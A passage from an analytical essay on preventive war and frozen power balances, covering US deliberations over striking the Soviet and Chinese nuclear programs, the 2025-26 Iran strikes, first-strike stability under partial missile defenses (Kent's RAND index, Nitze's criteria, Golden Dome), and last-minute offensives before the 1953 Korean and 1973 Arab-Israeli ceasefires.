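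Anderson and the Bikini board expected Soviet weapons to expose the United States to surprise attack, not to freeze the distribution of power. In the model, this difference can determine whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose the United States already held half of the prize, had a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and expected the war to destroy 30 percent of the prize permanently. If the winner then faced a 1 percent risk of loss per period, attacking would be worth 8.2. Waiting would be worth 8.4 if mutual deterrence also kept the risk at 1 percent, so there would be no reason to fight. But if the risk under mutual deterrence were 5 percent, waiting would be worth only 5.1. The case for preventive war therefore depended heavily on the belief that deterrence would be unreliable.

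Doolittle's ultimatum and Matthews's speech are closer to a race to gain power before the balance of power becomes fixed, because both men wanted to use a temporary lead to impose lasting terms. They are better evidence that officials can reason this way than that governments will act on that reasoning.

### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought China acquiring a nuclear bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how far his administration went toward preventing it. The documents show that officials ordered contingency plans for air attacks and studied covert raids, which contradicts the later claim by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, that the discussions had been talk rather than serious planning. The documents do not establish whether Kennedy would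 have ordered an attack, and historians still disagree about what he intended.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed measures against China ranging from propaganda and blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic in his covering memo. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in. That July, Kennedy told his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it and said that getting the bomb would make China more restrained.

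Taiwan was more willing. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed commando raids with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without the Chinese shooting down their planes. By December the Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking into nuclear weapons instead.

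Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether any of this was worth doing. In an October 1963 study, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so China would probably remain cautious. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, a major State Department study from that month described the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. If so, the coming freeze would mostly protect land that China already held and the United States was not trying to take, so in the model's terms the United States had little to gain by acting before the freeze.

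Johnson next studied the attack itself and reported in April 1964 that it would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Intelligence was also so poor that the attackers might miss important sites.

American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. But China was making the bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant that Johnson believed might never be completed. Lanzhou had produced satisfactory material by mid-January 1964, so a raid on Baotou after that would have left the uranium for the first bomb untouched. The analysts also misjudged the date of the test, predicting in late August that it would come after the end of the year.

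On September 15, 1964, the top advisers of Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided to let China test a bomb rather than take unprovoked military action alone. They left open the options of approaching Moscow again and of attacking if wider hostilities broke out. The president agreed. Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and had no interest in joint action. China tested its bomb on October 16.

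Some officials thought Robert Johnson had been too calm about China's nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, of the U.S. arms control agency, argued that the United States would suffer far more from losing two or three of its largest cities than China would from losing its own. This is a good argument that even a small arsenal can deter an attack. But Kennedy's worst fears did not come true, and Burr and Richelson judge that attacking China would have done far more harm than good.

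China was still open to attack after its nuclear test. It could not yet strike the United States, and in 1969, during fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, the Soviet Union, by then worried about its vulnerable nuclear neighbor, threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities.

### How often states attack nuclear programs

The Chinese case is one of many. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear infrastructure. Their statistical tests found that these events were more likely when the two states had already fought a violent conflict, when the state with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two states had opposed foreign policy interests. They found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation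 held attackers back.

Fox and colleagues later reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and reproduced the reported estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases. It is hard to know when a secret discussion was serious enough to count, or how many such discussions remain secret. Historians had no public documentation of Kennedy's deliberations about China, for example, until 1988.

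In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programs in states without nuclear weapons, beginning with Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Many took place during wars that had already begun. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Only two were surprise attacks in peacetime, both by Israel, which destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. A state already at war risks little more by attacking one more target, so the wartime cases are weaker evidence of what would make a government start a war.

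States seriously considered other attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. In the 1980s India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's program but reached an agreement instead.

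If states race to act before a rival is protected, conflict should become more likely as the rival's nuclear program nears completion. Sobek, Foster and Robison find this pattern in cross-national data on nuclear programs and militarized conflict. They explain it much as Fearon and Powell would, and add that a nuclear program takes years, which gives the side about to lose its advantage time to settle old grievances by force. However, states in dangerous regions may be both more likely to fight and more likely to complete a bomb program, and this alternative explanation is hard to rule out.

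### The attacks on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran fit all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors, but it was a much harder target than Iraq in 1981. Fuhrmann had earlier listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy to set the program back significantly, while Israel had needed to destroy only one in Iraq and one in Syria.

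The attack did not end the problem. A second war began in late February 2026 with massive American and Israeli strikes (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal, and Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead under the new 14-point memorandum. But in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors return. Iran had not given the International Atomic Energy Agency access to the bombed sites since June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

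Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who say the key sites are badly damaged, but that Iran may still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make up to ten bombs if it is processed further. Inspectors cannot check this, and in June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency had no information on the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

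Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful here. The first is that a single attack brings a lasting gain, but the attackers returned within nine months. If an attack has a cost of 1 and has to be repeated every four periods, the total cost is about 5.4 at the discount rate used earlier. The second is that the chance of success stays fixed, but bombing can lower it for the next attack by leaving the attacker less sure where the remaining material is. That uncertainty also makes it harder to tell when the window will close, so a government that fears a hidden bomb may want to strike early even though its attack is now less likely to succeed.

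None of this proves that the bombing failed. Iran might have built a weapon by now without it, and a delay is useful if it allows time for diplomacy or a change of government. But the delay has not removed the fear that motivated the attack.

### Cost or conscience?

The simplest explanation for American restraint in the late 1940s is that an attack would probably have failed. The Harmon Report estimated that the Soviet Union would keep most of its industry, and the Soviet army could have taken much of Europe. By the mid-1950s the United States might have won, but only by accepting enormous destruction. If it already held half of what was at stake and had a 90 percent chance of victory, a war that permanently destroyed more than about 44 percent of the total would still have been a worse choice than waiting, regardless of how patient it was.

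The effect of moral limits is harder to isolate. Gentile thinks the ideal of never striking first and doubts about what would justify an attack kept preventive war from becoming official policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war does not prevent anything "except peace", but Gentile believes Truman projected later ideas about deterrence back onto the 1940s. NSC-68 gives both military and moral reasons against preventive war, so it cannot show which would have been enough alone.

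Cases where an attack would have been easy are a better test. Fuhrmann notes that Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007, and Bush declined. Bush wrote that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would bring severe blowback. His reason concerned political consequences at least as much as principle, and it did not stop Israel, which felt more threatened, from bombing the reactor itself. Few leaders condemned the attack.

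India also feared condemnation when it held back from bombing Kahuta. These cases seem to conflict with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that such fears have no visible effect. But their analysis counts attacks that governments seriously considered and never made together with attacks they carried out, which makes it hard to detect a fear that stops a government only at the last moment. Their result is more convincing as evidence that political consequences do not stop governments from seriously considering attacks.

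China is the hardest case to assign to either explanation. An attack was unlikely to succeed, would have delayed a Chinese bomb by only a few years, and lacked Soviet support. Johnson was running for election as the peace candidate, and his planners doubted that a Chinese bomb mattered enough to justify a war. Any of these reasons could have been decisive. But the September decision shows that his advisers objected to an unprovoked attack, but not to every attack. That November, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear program was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and worth targeting if the United States began heavy bombing there.

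## Missile shields: the danger of a half-built defense

A country could avoid nuclear retaliation by bombing its rival's nuclear plants, or by building a missile shield to shoot down whatever the rival launches. If both sides had shields that stopped every warhead, neither could use nuclear missiles to take anything from the other. But a shield takes years to build, and for part of that time it may protect only a country that strikes first.

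### Why a partial shield can reward a first strike

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike by either would leave the other with 100. Without shields, those 100 land on the attacker. If each side has a shield that stops 200 warheads, 800 still get through in a full attack, but the attacker's shield stops all 100 fired in retaliation. If each shield stops 1,000, it blocks the first strike as well.

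The middle case is the dangerous one because the first warheads to land do most of the harm. Suppose the first 100 destroy half of what a country values, the next 100 destroy half of what remains, and so on. A shield that stops 200 warheads hardly helps a country that waits and is attacked, since it loses more than 99 percent whether 1,000 warheads land or 800. But if the country attacks first and leaves its enemy only 100 warheads to fire back, the shield stops them all, and the country loses nothing instead of half. The last column of the table shows how likely a country must think an attack is before striking first lowers its expected losses.

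| Warheads each shield stops | Land in a full attack | Land in retaliation | Suspicion needed to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | 29% |
| 200 | 800 | 0 | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No reason to strike |

The example assumes that the victim always keeps 100 warheads, which is reasonable if the attacker has warheads to spare or if only the attacker has a shield. Otherwise, the victim's shield also protects the victim's own missiles. If the victim's shield stops 200 attacking warheads, and each one that arrives destroys 0.9 of a warhead on average, the victim keeps 280 warheads and 80 get through the attacker's shield in retaliation. The shields then lower the threshold only from 50 to 43 percent. So the danger of an intermediate shield depends heavily on both sides' missile forces.

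### The RAND studies

In March 1983 President Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that critics called Star Wars, followed. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a directive on how officials should describe the program, denied that the United States was seeking superiority. It envisioned phasing defenses into both sides' forces after consulting Moscow, which would have no veto. Reagan also offered to share the technology.

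Glenn Kent, a retired air force general, studied what might happen while missile defenses were only partly built. He worked at RAND, a research organization with close ties to the air force, and RAND published his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, in 2008. Kent assumed that the defenses could stop a given number of warheads, without judging whether they would work, and asked what each side would then gain by striking first.

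Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, counted only ballistic missiles, not bombers. They distinguished two kinds of safety. A country has assured survival if its shield can stop every warhead its rival owns. It has conditional survival if the shield can stop only the warheads its rival would have left after being attacked, so the country is safe only if it strikes first.

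In one of their cases, each side has a shield that can stop 3,800 warheads. The United States has 5,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,000. If the United States attacks Soviet missile silos, it has only 1,500 warheads suited to the job, and the Soviet shield stops them all. The Soviet Union then retaliates with all 7,000, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union attacks first, it can send 5,000 such warheads, and 1,200 get through. That leaves the United States with 3,800, all of which the Soviet shield can stop. With equal shields, only the Soviet Union would have had conditional survival, because it could block all retaliation if it struck first. To avoid this, Kent calculated, the United States would have had to build its defenses almost twice as fast as the Soviet Union.

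Kent and DeValk nevertheless found that a stable transition was possible if the defenses themselves were very likely to survive an attack. It became less likely if an attacker could destroy the defenses, or if both sides kept adding weapons able to destroy hard targets, such as silos, without making their own forces harder to destroy. In either case, an attacker can do more by striking first, either by disabling the other side's shield or by leaving that side fewer missiles for retaliation.

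### Measuring the temptation to strike first

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) set defenses aside and developed a way to compare offensive forces. For each side, Kent compared the outcome of striking first with the outcome of striking second, weighting the latter by the chance that the other side would attack. Analysts usually asked whether a Soviet attack would leave Moscow worse off than peace would, but Kent thought this was the wrong comparison in a crisis, when leaders who hold back may be attacked anyway.

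The method starts by calculating how many warheads an attacker would use to destroy the other side's forces, beginning with the easiest targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground. This gives the number of warheads each side would have left to use against cities, industry and other things the enemy values. The 1988 study found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It also found that cutting their numbers would do little to improve stability, and could reduce it, unless the remaining weapons were harder to destroy.

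Some of the results were awkward for advocates of arms control. Sending more submarines to sea and putting more bombers on alert in a crisis looked stabilizing, although many people thought it would make war more likely. Even some cheating on treaties could improve stability, because an enemy cannot target weapons it cannot find. Kent and his colleagues chose not to emphasize that finding.

In 1989 Kent and David Thaler turned the comparison into an index. The cost of a war to one side is

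C = D(own) + 0.3 × [1 − D(rival)],

where each D is the share of a country's value that the war destroys. The second term counts it as a cost if the rival escapes damage, but gives this less weight than a country's own losses. If both sides lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.79. The index is then

(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union),

where C₁ is the cost of striking first and C₂ the cost of striking second. It runs from 0, when at least one side could strike first at no cost, to 1, when neither side gains anything by going first. In the example with 1,000 warheads on each side, counting every warhead that lands as damage, the index is about 0.19 without shields. It falls to 0.06 when the shields stop 50 warheads and to almost zero when they stop 200, then reaches 1 when they stop everything.

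Kent found the same dip when he applied the index to the actual forces of 1989. Stability was fairly good with no defenses and good again with very strong defenses on both sides. He called the dip in between a "sinkhole". It occurred when the American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet shield about 2,000 to 5,000. The sinkhole was deeper where the Soviet shield was weaker, partly because few Soviet bombers were on alert. If a shield stopped American missiles, American bombers could still retaliate, but the Soviet bomber force was too small to make up for blocked Soviet missiles.

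Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that building nationwide defenses in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability. They thought a small shield might be safe if it could stop an accidental launch or a third country's attack without stopping much of a superpower's retaliation. But the planned first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative seemed to exceed that level. They also considered effective bombers on both sides critical to any attempt to move from offense to defense.

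The index does not account for preventive war. It indicates good stability when only one side has a strong shield, because the unprotected side suffers terribly whether it strikes first or second. But that side, like South in the earlier example of two neighbors, may have a strong reason to attack before the shield is finished, even if the transition stays out of the sinkhole.

Paul Chrzanowski of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had run similar models. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991) warned that they were useful for only a narrow class of questions and depended on many assumptions, such as how many forces are on alert and whether missiles are launched promptly after an attack. He thought their main lesson, that forces need survivable bases, was self-evident. Kent used the index to compare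 forces rather than to measure how stable any of them were. His finding that a sinkhole exists is therefore much more reliable than his estimate of its boundaries.

Kent once briefed a senior SDI official on these results. According to the RAND memoir, the official walked up to the chart, put a finger near its least stable point and said, "This is where we want to be."

### Nitze's criteria for a defense worth deploying

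Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, had already proposed conditions for building a shield. He set out the administration's "strategic concept" in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech lists three stages: deep cuts in offensive weapons, a transition to greater reliance on non-nuclear defenses, and perhaps, eventually, the elimination of nuclear weapons.

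*The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lists the three tests he gave for the defenses:

- **Effectiveness:** The defenses have to work.
- **Survivability:** They have to survive an attack on themselves. Otherwise a country would have a reason to destroy its rival's shield at the start of a war.
- **Cost-effectiveness at the margin:** Adding more defense has to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Otherwise the rival can keep adding missiles, and the shield may never get past the intermediate stage.

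The third test resembles Jervis's question about what it costs to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. Passing all three tests does not make a transition safe. In the case where both shields stop 3,800 warheads, the defenses could be effective, cheap and impossible to destroy and still reward a Soviet first strike. Nitze's tests cover whether a shield is worth building, but judging whether the forces around it are ready for it takes calculations like Kent's.

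Some of SDI's supporters saw the criteria as sabotage. Daniel Graham, a retired general who led a group lobbying for missile defense, claimed that Nitze had introduced them to kill the program. General William Burns, who had served on Nitze's negotiating team, replied that they were meant to kill only an early, imprudent deployment, when nobody knew what the country would deploy or whether it would work.

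Reagan's advisers returned to the issue on February 3, 1987. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, which are not a verbatim record, show Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger comparing phased deployment to building a house, starting with the foundation. The first phase might consist of 60 orbiting "garages" holding interceptors that could destroy about 2,000 weapons, perhaps as early as 1993. Weinberger said this would not be destabilizing as long as it could hit missiles in the boost phase, while their rockets were still burning. But such interceptors could hit retaliating missiles as well as attacking ones, so his argument does not answer Kent's objection.

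Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said it would be unwise to build the first phase if the later ones were needed for stability. He said the first phase had to be good for the country on its own. Weinberger agreed and thought it could meet that test. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to know what the next phases would be before the United States broke with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Otherwise, the Soviet Union might respond by abandoning the treaty too.

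A memo in the State Department's published records from this debate warned that a draft directive would replace Nitze's three tests with a single test of whether a deployment was an integral part of the whole system. A half-built shield could easily pass that test, since its parts would be integral to the full design even if the rest were never built. But a paper attached to Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 261* still listed all three of Nitze's tests.

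Supporters expected a fairly short transition. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990's* (1987) estimated five to seven years from a decision to deploy until completion. The United States never deployed the system, so the RAND predictions went untested. Soviet negotiators argued that if SDI went ahead, they would have to build up their long-range missiles instead of reducing them. This is evidence that even the prospect of a shield can encourage an arms race, but not that it leads to preventive war. One reason it might not is that, by Kent's estimates, both superpowers already had large forces that would survive a first strike.

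### What the United States is building now

The idea returned in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a defense of the American homeland against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The project is called Golden Dome. In September 2026, its head, General Michael Guetlein, gave the first public details of how the Pentagon would carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks meant to kill the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as directed energy.

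The most controversial part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests of tasks such as sending data from sensors to interceptors. The tests were the first of four milestones in a prize competition. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and contracts to produce a full fleet would follow only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible.

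In July 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defense in a special budget act, including $5.6 billion for the orbiting interceptors. For 2027 Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome through a similar act. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported in August that, according to the program's head, the effort would probably end if it received no additional funding. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that the act was unlikely to pass. Guetlein puts the total cost of his program at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. Guetlein says outside estimators misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

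The numbers involved make Nitze's third test very hard to pass. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison*, a 2025 interview, the defense analyst Todd Harrison explains why. A modern missile's rocket burns for about three minutes, and detecting the launch and deciding to fire may take one of them. An interceptor therefore has to start close to the missile, but satellites in low orbit are always moving. By Harrison's estimate, it takes about 500 interceptors in orbit to keep one within range. If the defense fires two at each missile, it needs 1,000 in orbit for every missile a rival can launch at once. Stopping 100 missiles would take 100,000. (Harrison says 200,000, but his own ratios give half that.)

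So if an additional missile costs a rival $100 million, the defense is cheaper only if each interceptor costs less than $100,000, including launch. An interceptor has more time, fifteen or twenty minutes, if it targets warheads later, as they coast through space. Harrison calculates that about 2,000 interceptors in orbit would keep 100 within range. But by then a missile may have released ten warheads, along with decoys. Even with no decoys and only one shot at each warhead, the defense would need 200 interceptors in orbit for each such missile, and each would have to cost less than $500,000.

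The shield might also fail the second test, survivability, because a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites over a wide area. Harrison describes an American test in the early 1960s that is now thought to have ruined the electronics of about a third of the satellites then in orbit. He expects designers to protect the interceptors against this and thinks Russia would try it only in desperation, but a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may well be desperate.

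### How Russia and China could respond

Russia and China have both criticized Golden Dome. In 2025 Harrison expected Russia to respond mainly with decoys and more warheads on its existing missiles, because it already struggles to maintain its nuclear forces. He thought China would continue its rapid buildup. Peters (2026) supports the shield in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He suspects that the complaints are partly for show, since both countries are building defenses of their own, and sees little evidence that either will deploy long-range weapons faster because of Golden Dome. Both arsenals were already growing before Trump announced the project, so it is hard to tell from their growth whether he is right.

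The kind of weapons a country builds in response to a shield matters as much as the number. Putting more warheads on each missile makes it easier to overwhelm a shield, but it also makes each missile a more valuable target. In the RAND memoir, Kent makes this criticism of a 1980s American plan to put 50 missiles with ten warheads each in vulnerable silos. If Russia did something similar, each side could gain more by striking first, even if the shield stopped very little.

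Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would go around a missile shield by carrying a nuclear warhead under water across an ocean to a coastal target. President Putin presented it in 2018 along with other new weapons that he said could get past American missile defenses. Interceptors in space cannot reach anything under water. The torpedo would take many hours to cross an ocean, so it is much better suited to retaliation than to destroying missiles before their owner can launch them.

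That could make an unfinished shield less dangerous. In the example with 1,000 warheads on each side, a shield that stops 200 lets the attacker escape unharmed. If the victim also had ten torpedoes at sea, the attacker could no longer count on that. The torpedoes would do for Russia what Kent thought American bombers did for the United States. But they would also mean that even a shield that stopped every missile would not make the country safe. A freeze would then require defenses against torpedoes, bombers, cruise missiles and any weapons developed later. Fearon doubts that even AI could produce a perfect shield.

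### The argument about the years before completion

Supporters of missile defense have long argued that the lack of shields makes crises dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, from the SDI years, says that when neither side has defenses, fear and uncertainty could drive leaders to launch in a panic. Peters adds that Russia or China could fire a handful of missiles at an undefended United States to frighten it into backing down in a regional war. If the United States had a shield, they would have to fire dozens or hundreds for the same effect. That would almost certainly bring a massive response, so they would be less likely to try.

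This is a good argument for a shield that can stop a few missiles, but a weaker answer to Kent, who was concerned with a full-scale attack followed by a weakened retaliation. Peters defines stability as neither side having an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and says defenses fit this definition because they make an adversary's strike less effective. That covers only the adversary's incentive to strike first, but the adversary also has to consider whether the United States, now better protected, might do so.

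Peters grants that the critics' logic may work in theory but says there is no evidence that a well-defended country would be more likely to attack. He points out that the United States did not strike the Soviet Union during the first fifteen years of the Cold War, when he thinks it could have done so successfully, or China in the early 1960s. But the American war plans of the late 1940s gave much less reason to expect success, and a raid on China would probably have delayed its nuclear program by only a few years. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected to escape retaliation entirely, and even weaker evidence of what a frightened rival would do first.

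Kent's calculations had two sides, but the United States now faces both Russia and China. Peters's strongest argument is that together they might be able to destroy enough American weapons to make a first strike attractive, even if neither could alone. A shield that protected American missiles and bombers would then preserve the country's ability to retaliate. But he acknowledges that a country that has secure forces and can win by striking first could look highly threatening to weaker rivals.

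Whether a shield threatens a rival's ability to retaliate depends partly on what it defends. Protecting leaders and missile bases from a surprise attack helps a country strike back, while protecting its cities also helps it avoid retaliation if it attacks first. Golden Dome's first stage, as Guetlein describes it, is mostly meant to stop small attacks and may stay below the level of defense that Kent and Thaler thought would cause problems. The second stage could exceed that level, especially for China, which has a smaller arsenal than Russia and would have fewer weapons left for a shield to stop.

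A slow program gives rivals time to adjust, which makes the sudden shift in power in Powell's account of preventive war less likely. But it also lengthens the period when a shield may be able to stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. If Congress stopped funding the program partway through the second stage, that period could last indefinitely.

During that time the United States would be safer if its rivals' weapons were harder to destroy, because those rivals would have less reason to fear a first strike. Officials have not always welcomed this idea. Kent recalls that around 1985 a government working group criticized one of his arms control proposals because it allowed, and even encouraged, the Soviet Union to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable. The group deleted the objection only after he protested.

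## Ceasefire lines and cut-off dates: freezes set by agreement

Nobody has yet built a shield that stops everything, so researchers can only predict what rivals would do just before one was finished. Ceasefires provide evidence from a similar situation. When two armies agree to stop where they stand on a known day, they freeze the distribution of territory, and historians can check what each army did in the weeks before.

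Such a freeze differs from a technological one because either side can break the agreement later. In the model, a ceasefire lowers the risk of losing ground but does not bring it near zero, so the reward for a last-minute grab should be smaller. However, the armies are already at war. One more attack would harm them much less than starting a war would, which makes a rush more likely than in peacetime.

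### Korea, summer 1953

Truce talks in Korea began in July 1951. By the spring of 1953 the main dispute was over prisoners, and both sides had accepted that the armistice line would follow the front. The monthly figures below come from Korean War Online's *The Last Offensive*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history. The Communist casualty figures are estimates by the American-led United Nations Command.

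| 1953 | The talks | Communist casualties | UN casualties | Communist artillery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Exchange of sick and wounded prisoners | 10,500 | 4,343 | 51,690 |
| May | Final UN offer on May 25 | 16,454 | 7,570 | 99,340 |
| June | Deal on prisoners on June 8 | 36,346 | 23,161 | 329,130 |
| July | Armistice on July 27 | 72,112 | 29,629 | 375,565 |

Some of this rise would probably have happened anyway. Mud from the spring thaw kept attacks small in April, and the Chinese had spent the winter building up ammunition. But the attacks also closely followed events in the talks. The Chinese began shelling a group of outposts near the truce site on May 25, just after the UN offer, and their infantry attacked three days later. On June 10, two days after the deal on prisoners, the Chinese began what was then their biggest drive since the spring of 1951. In nine days they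 pushed South Korean troops back an average of 3 kilometers along a 13-kilometer front. The South Koreans suffered more than 7,300 casualties, and the attackers an estimated 6,600.

The negotiators agreed on a demarcation line on June 17. The next day South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, who opposed the armistice, began releasing some 27,000 North Korean prisoners. The two sides had just agreed how to handle these prisoners, and the signing was delayed by more than a month.

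University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Telegram of the Soviet Chargé to the PRC* (1953), a translated Soviet document, records China's plan for that month. On July 3 Chinese officials told the Soviet embassy that they intended to strike South Korean troops before the signing "in order to move the front line to the south". They would then argue that Rhee's delay had changed the situation and propose redrawing the line. If the other side refused, they would eventually accept the line of June 17. A day later Molotov (1953), in *Telegram from USSR Foreign Minister V.M. Molotov to Soviet Ambassador in Beijing*, replied that Moscow considered the measures correct. This exchange is very direct evidence of motive. It also shows that China was ready to accept casualties to gain ground, but not to give up the armistice for it.

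The Chinese launched their main attack on the night of July 13, against a bulge in the front near the town of Kumsong. They advanced about six miles and flattened the bulge. A counterattack won back some of the ground but stopped at the Kumsong River on July 20. The U.S. Eighth Army estimated that the Chinese suffered more than 28,000 casualties in the operation and its aftermath.

Meanwhile the Communist negotiators stalled. *Finale*, the next chapter of the official history on Korean War Online, says they were unlikely to have come to terms before the offensive was over, whatever Rhee did. On July 16 they asked for a recess, and their troops used it to consolidate. On July 19 they said they were ready to finish and asked for a new line. Staff officers then drew one, based largely on where the troops now stood, and completed it early on July 23.

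Under the model, a known date should bunch attempts near the end, and they did bunch there. But the model treated the date as outside the actors' control. In Korea the attacker could postpone the freeze until it had finished attacking, which removes much of the risk of moving late. A third party can also move the date, as Rhee did. If the Chinese had timed the June offensive to end the war with a success, as some UN officers believed, Rhee's delay meant they had to mount a second one.

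The Communists also had motives other than territory. General Mark Clark, the UN commander, thought a principal reason for the offensive was to give the South Koreans a "bloody nose" and show them that marching north would be harder than it sounded. Most of the attacks fell on South Korean units, which supports his view, and the Chinese plan also mentions isolating Rhee. In the last days of the war the Communists even attacked hills inside the future demilitarized zone, which a wish for a better line cannot explain, because both armies would have to leave the zone.

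The UN side reacted differently to the same deadline. Its commanders gave up several outposts, including Pork Chop Hill on July 11, because they judged that the ground was not worth the lives it would take to hold.

### The Third Army, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By October 18 Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were trying to get behind Egypt's Third Army, which was dug in on the far bank. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted a quick ceasefire to save his Egyptian allies, and US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger flew to Moscow to negotiate one.

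According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Kissinger saw the trip partly as a way to give Israel more time to advance. Once he and Brezhnev had a text, he told the American ambassador to the United Nations to proceed "at a deliberate pace". He also sent word to the Israelis that he could accept it if they took slightly longer than the twelve hours allowed before the ceasefire began. As in Korea, the side that was gaining ground had some control over when the fighting stopped, this time through its patron.

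On October 22, hours before the deadline, Kissinger was in Israel. General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, told him that Israel had not finished the Third Army but thought it could in two or three days. Kissinger told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight, while he was flying home. Meir said that if the Egyptians didn't stop, Israel wouldn't. Kissinger replied, "Even if they do," according to the transcript quoted in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003).

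The ceasefire took effect that evening and broke down within hours. Israel sent large amounts of equipment across the canal during the night. By October 24 it had surrounded the Third Army and the city of Suez, and its forces were within 100 kilometers of Cairo, according to the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *The War of Attrition and the Yom Kippur War, 1968-1973*. Elazar, who had needed two or three days, got about two. A second ceasefire ended the war on October 25. The whole war killed about 2,200 Israeli soldiers and 8,500 Arabs. The number who died in the last three days is harder to establish.

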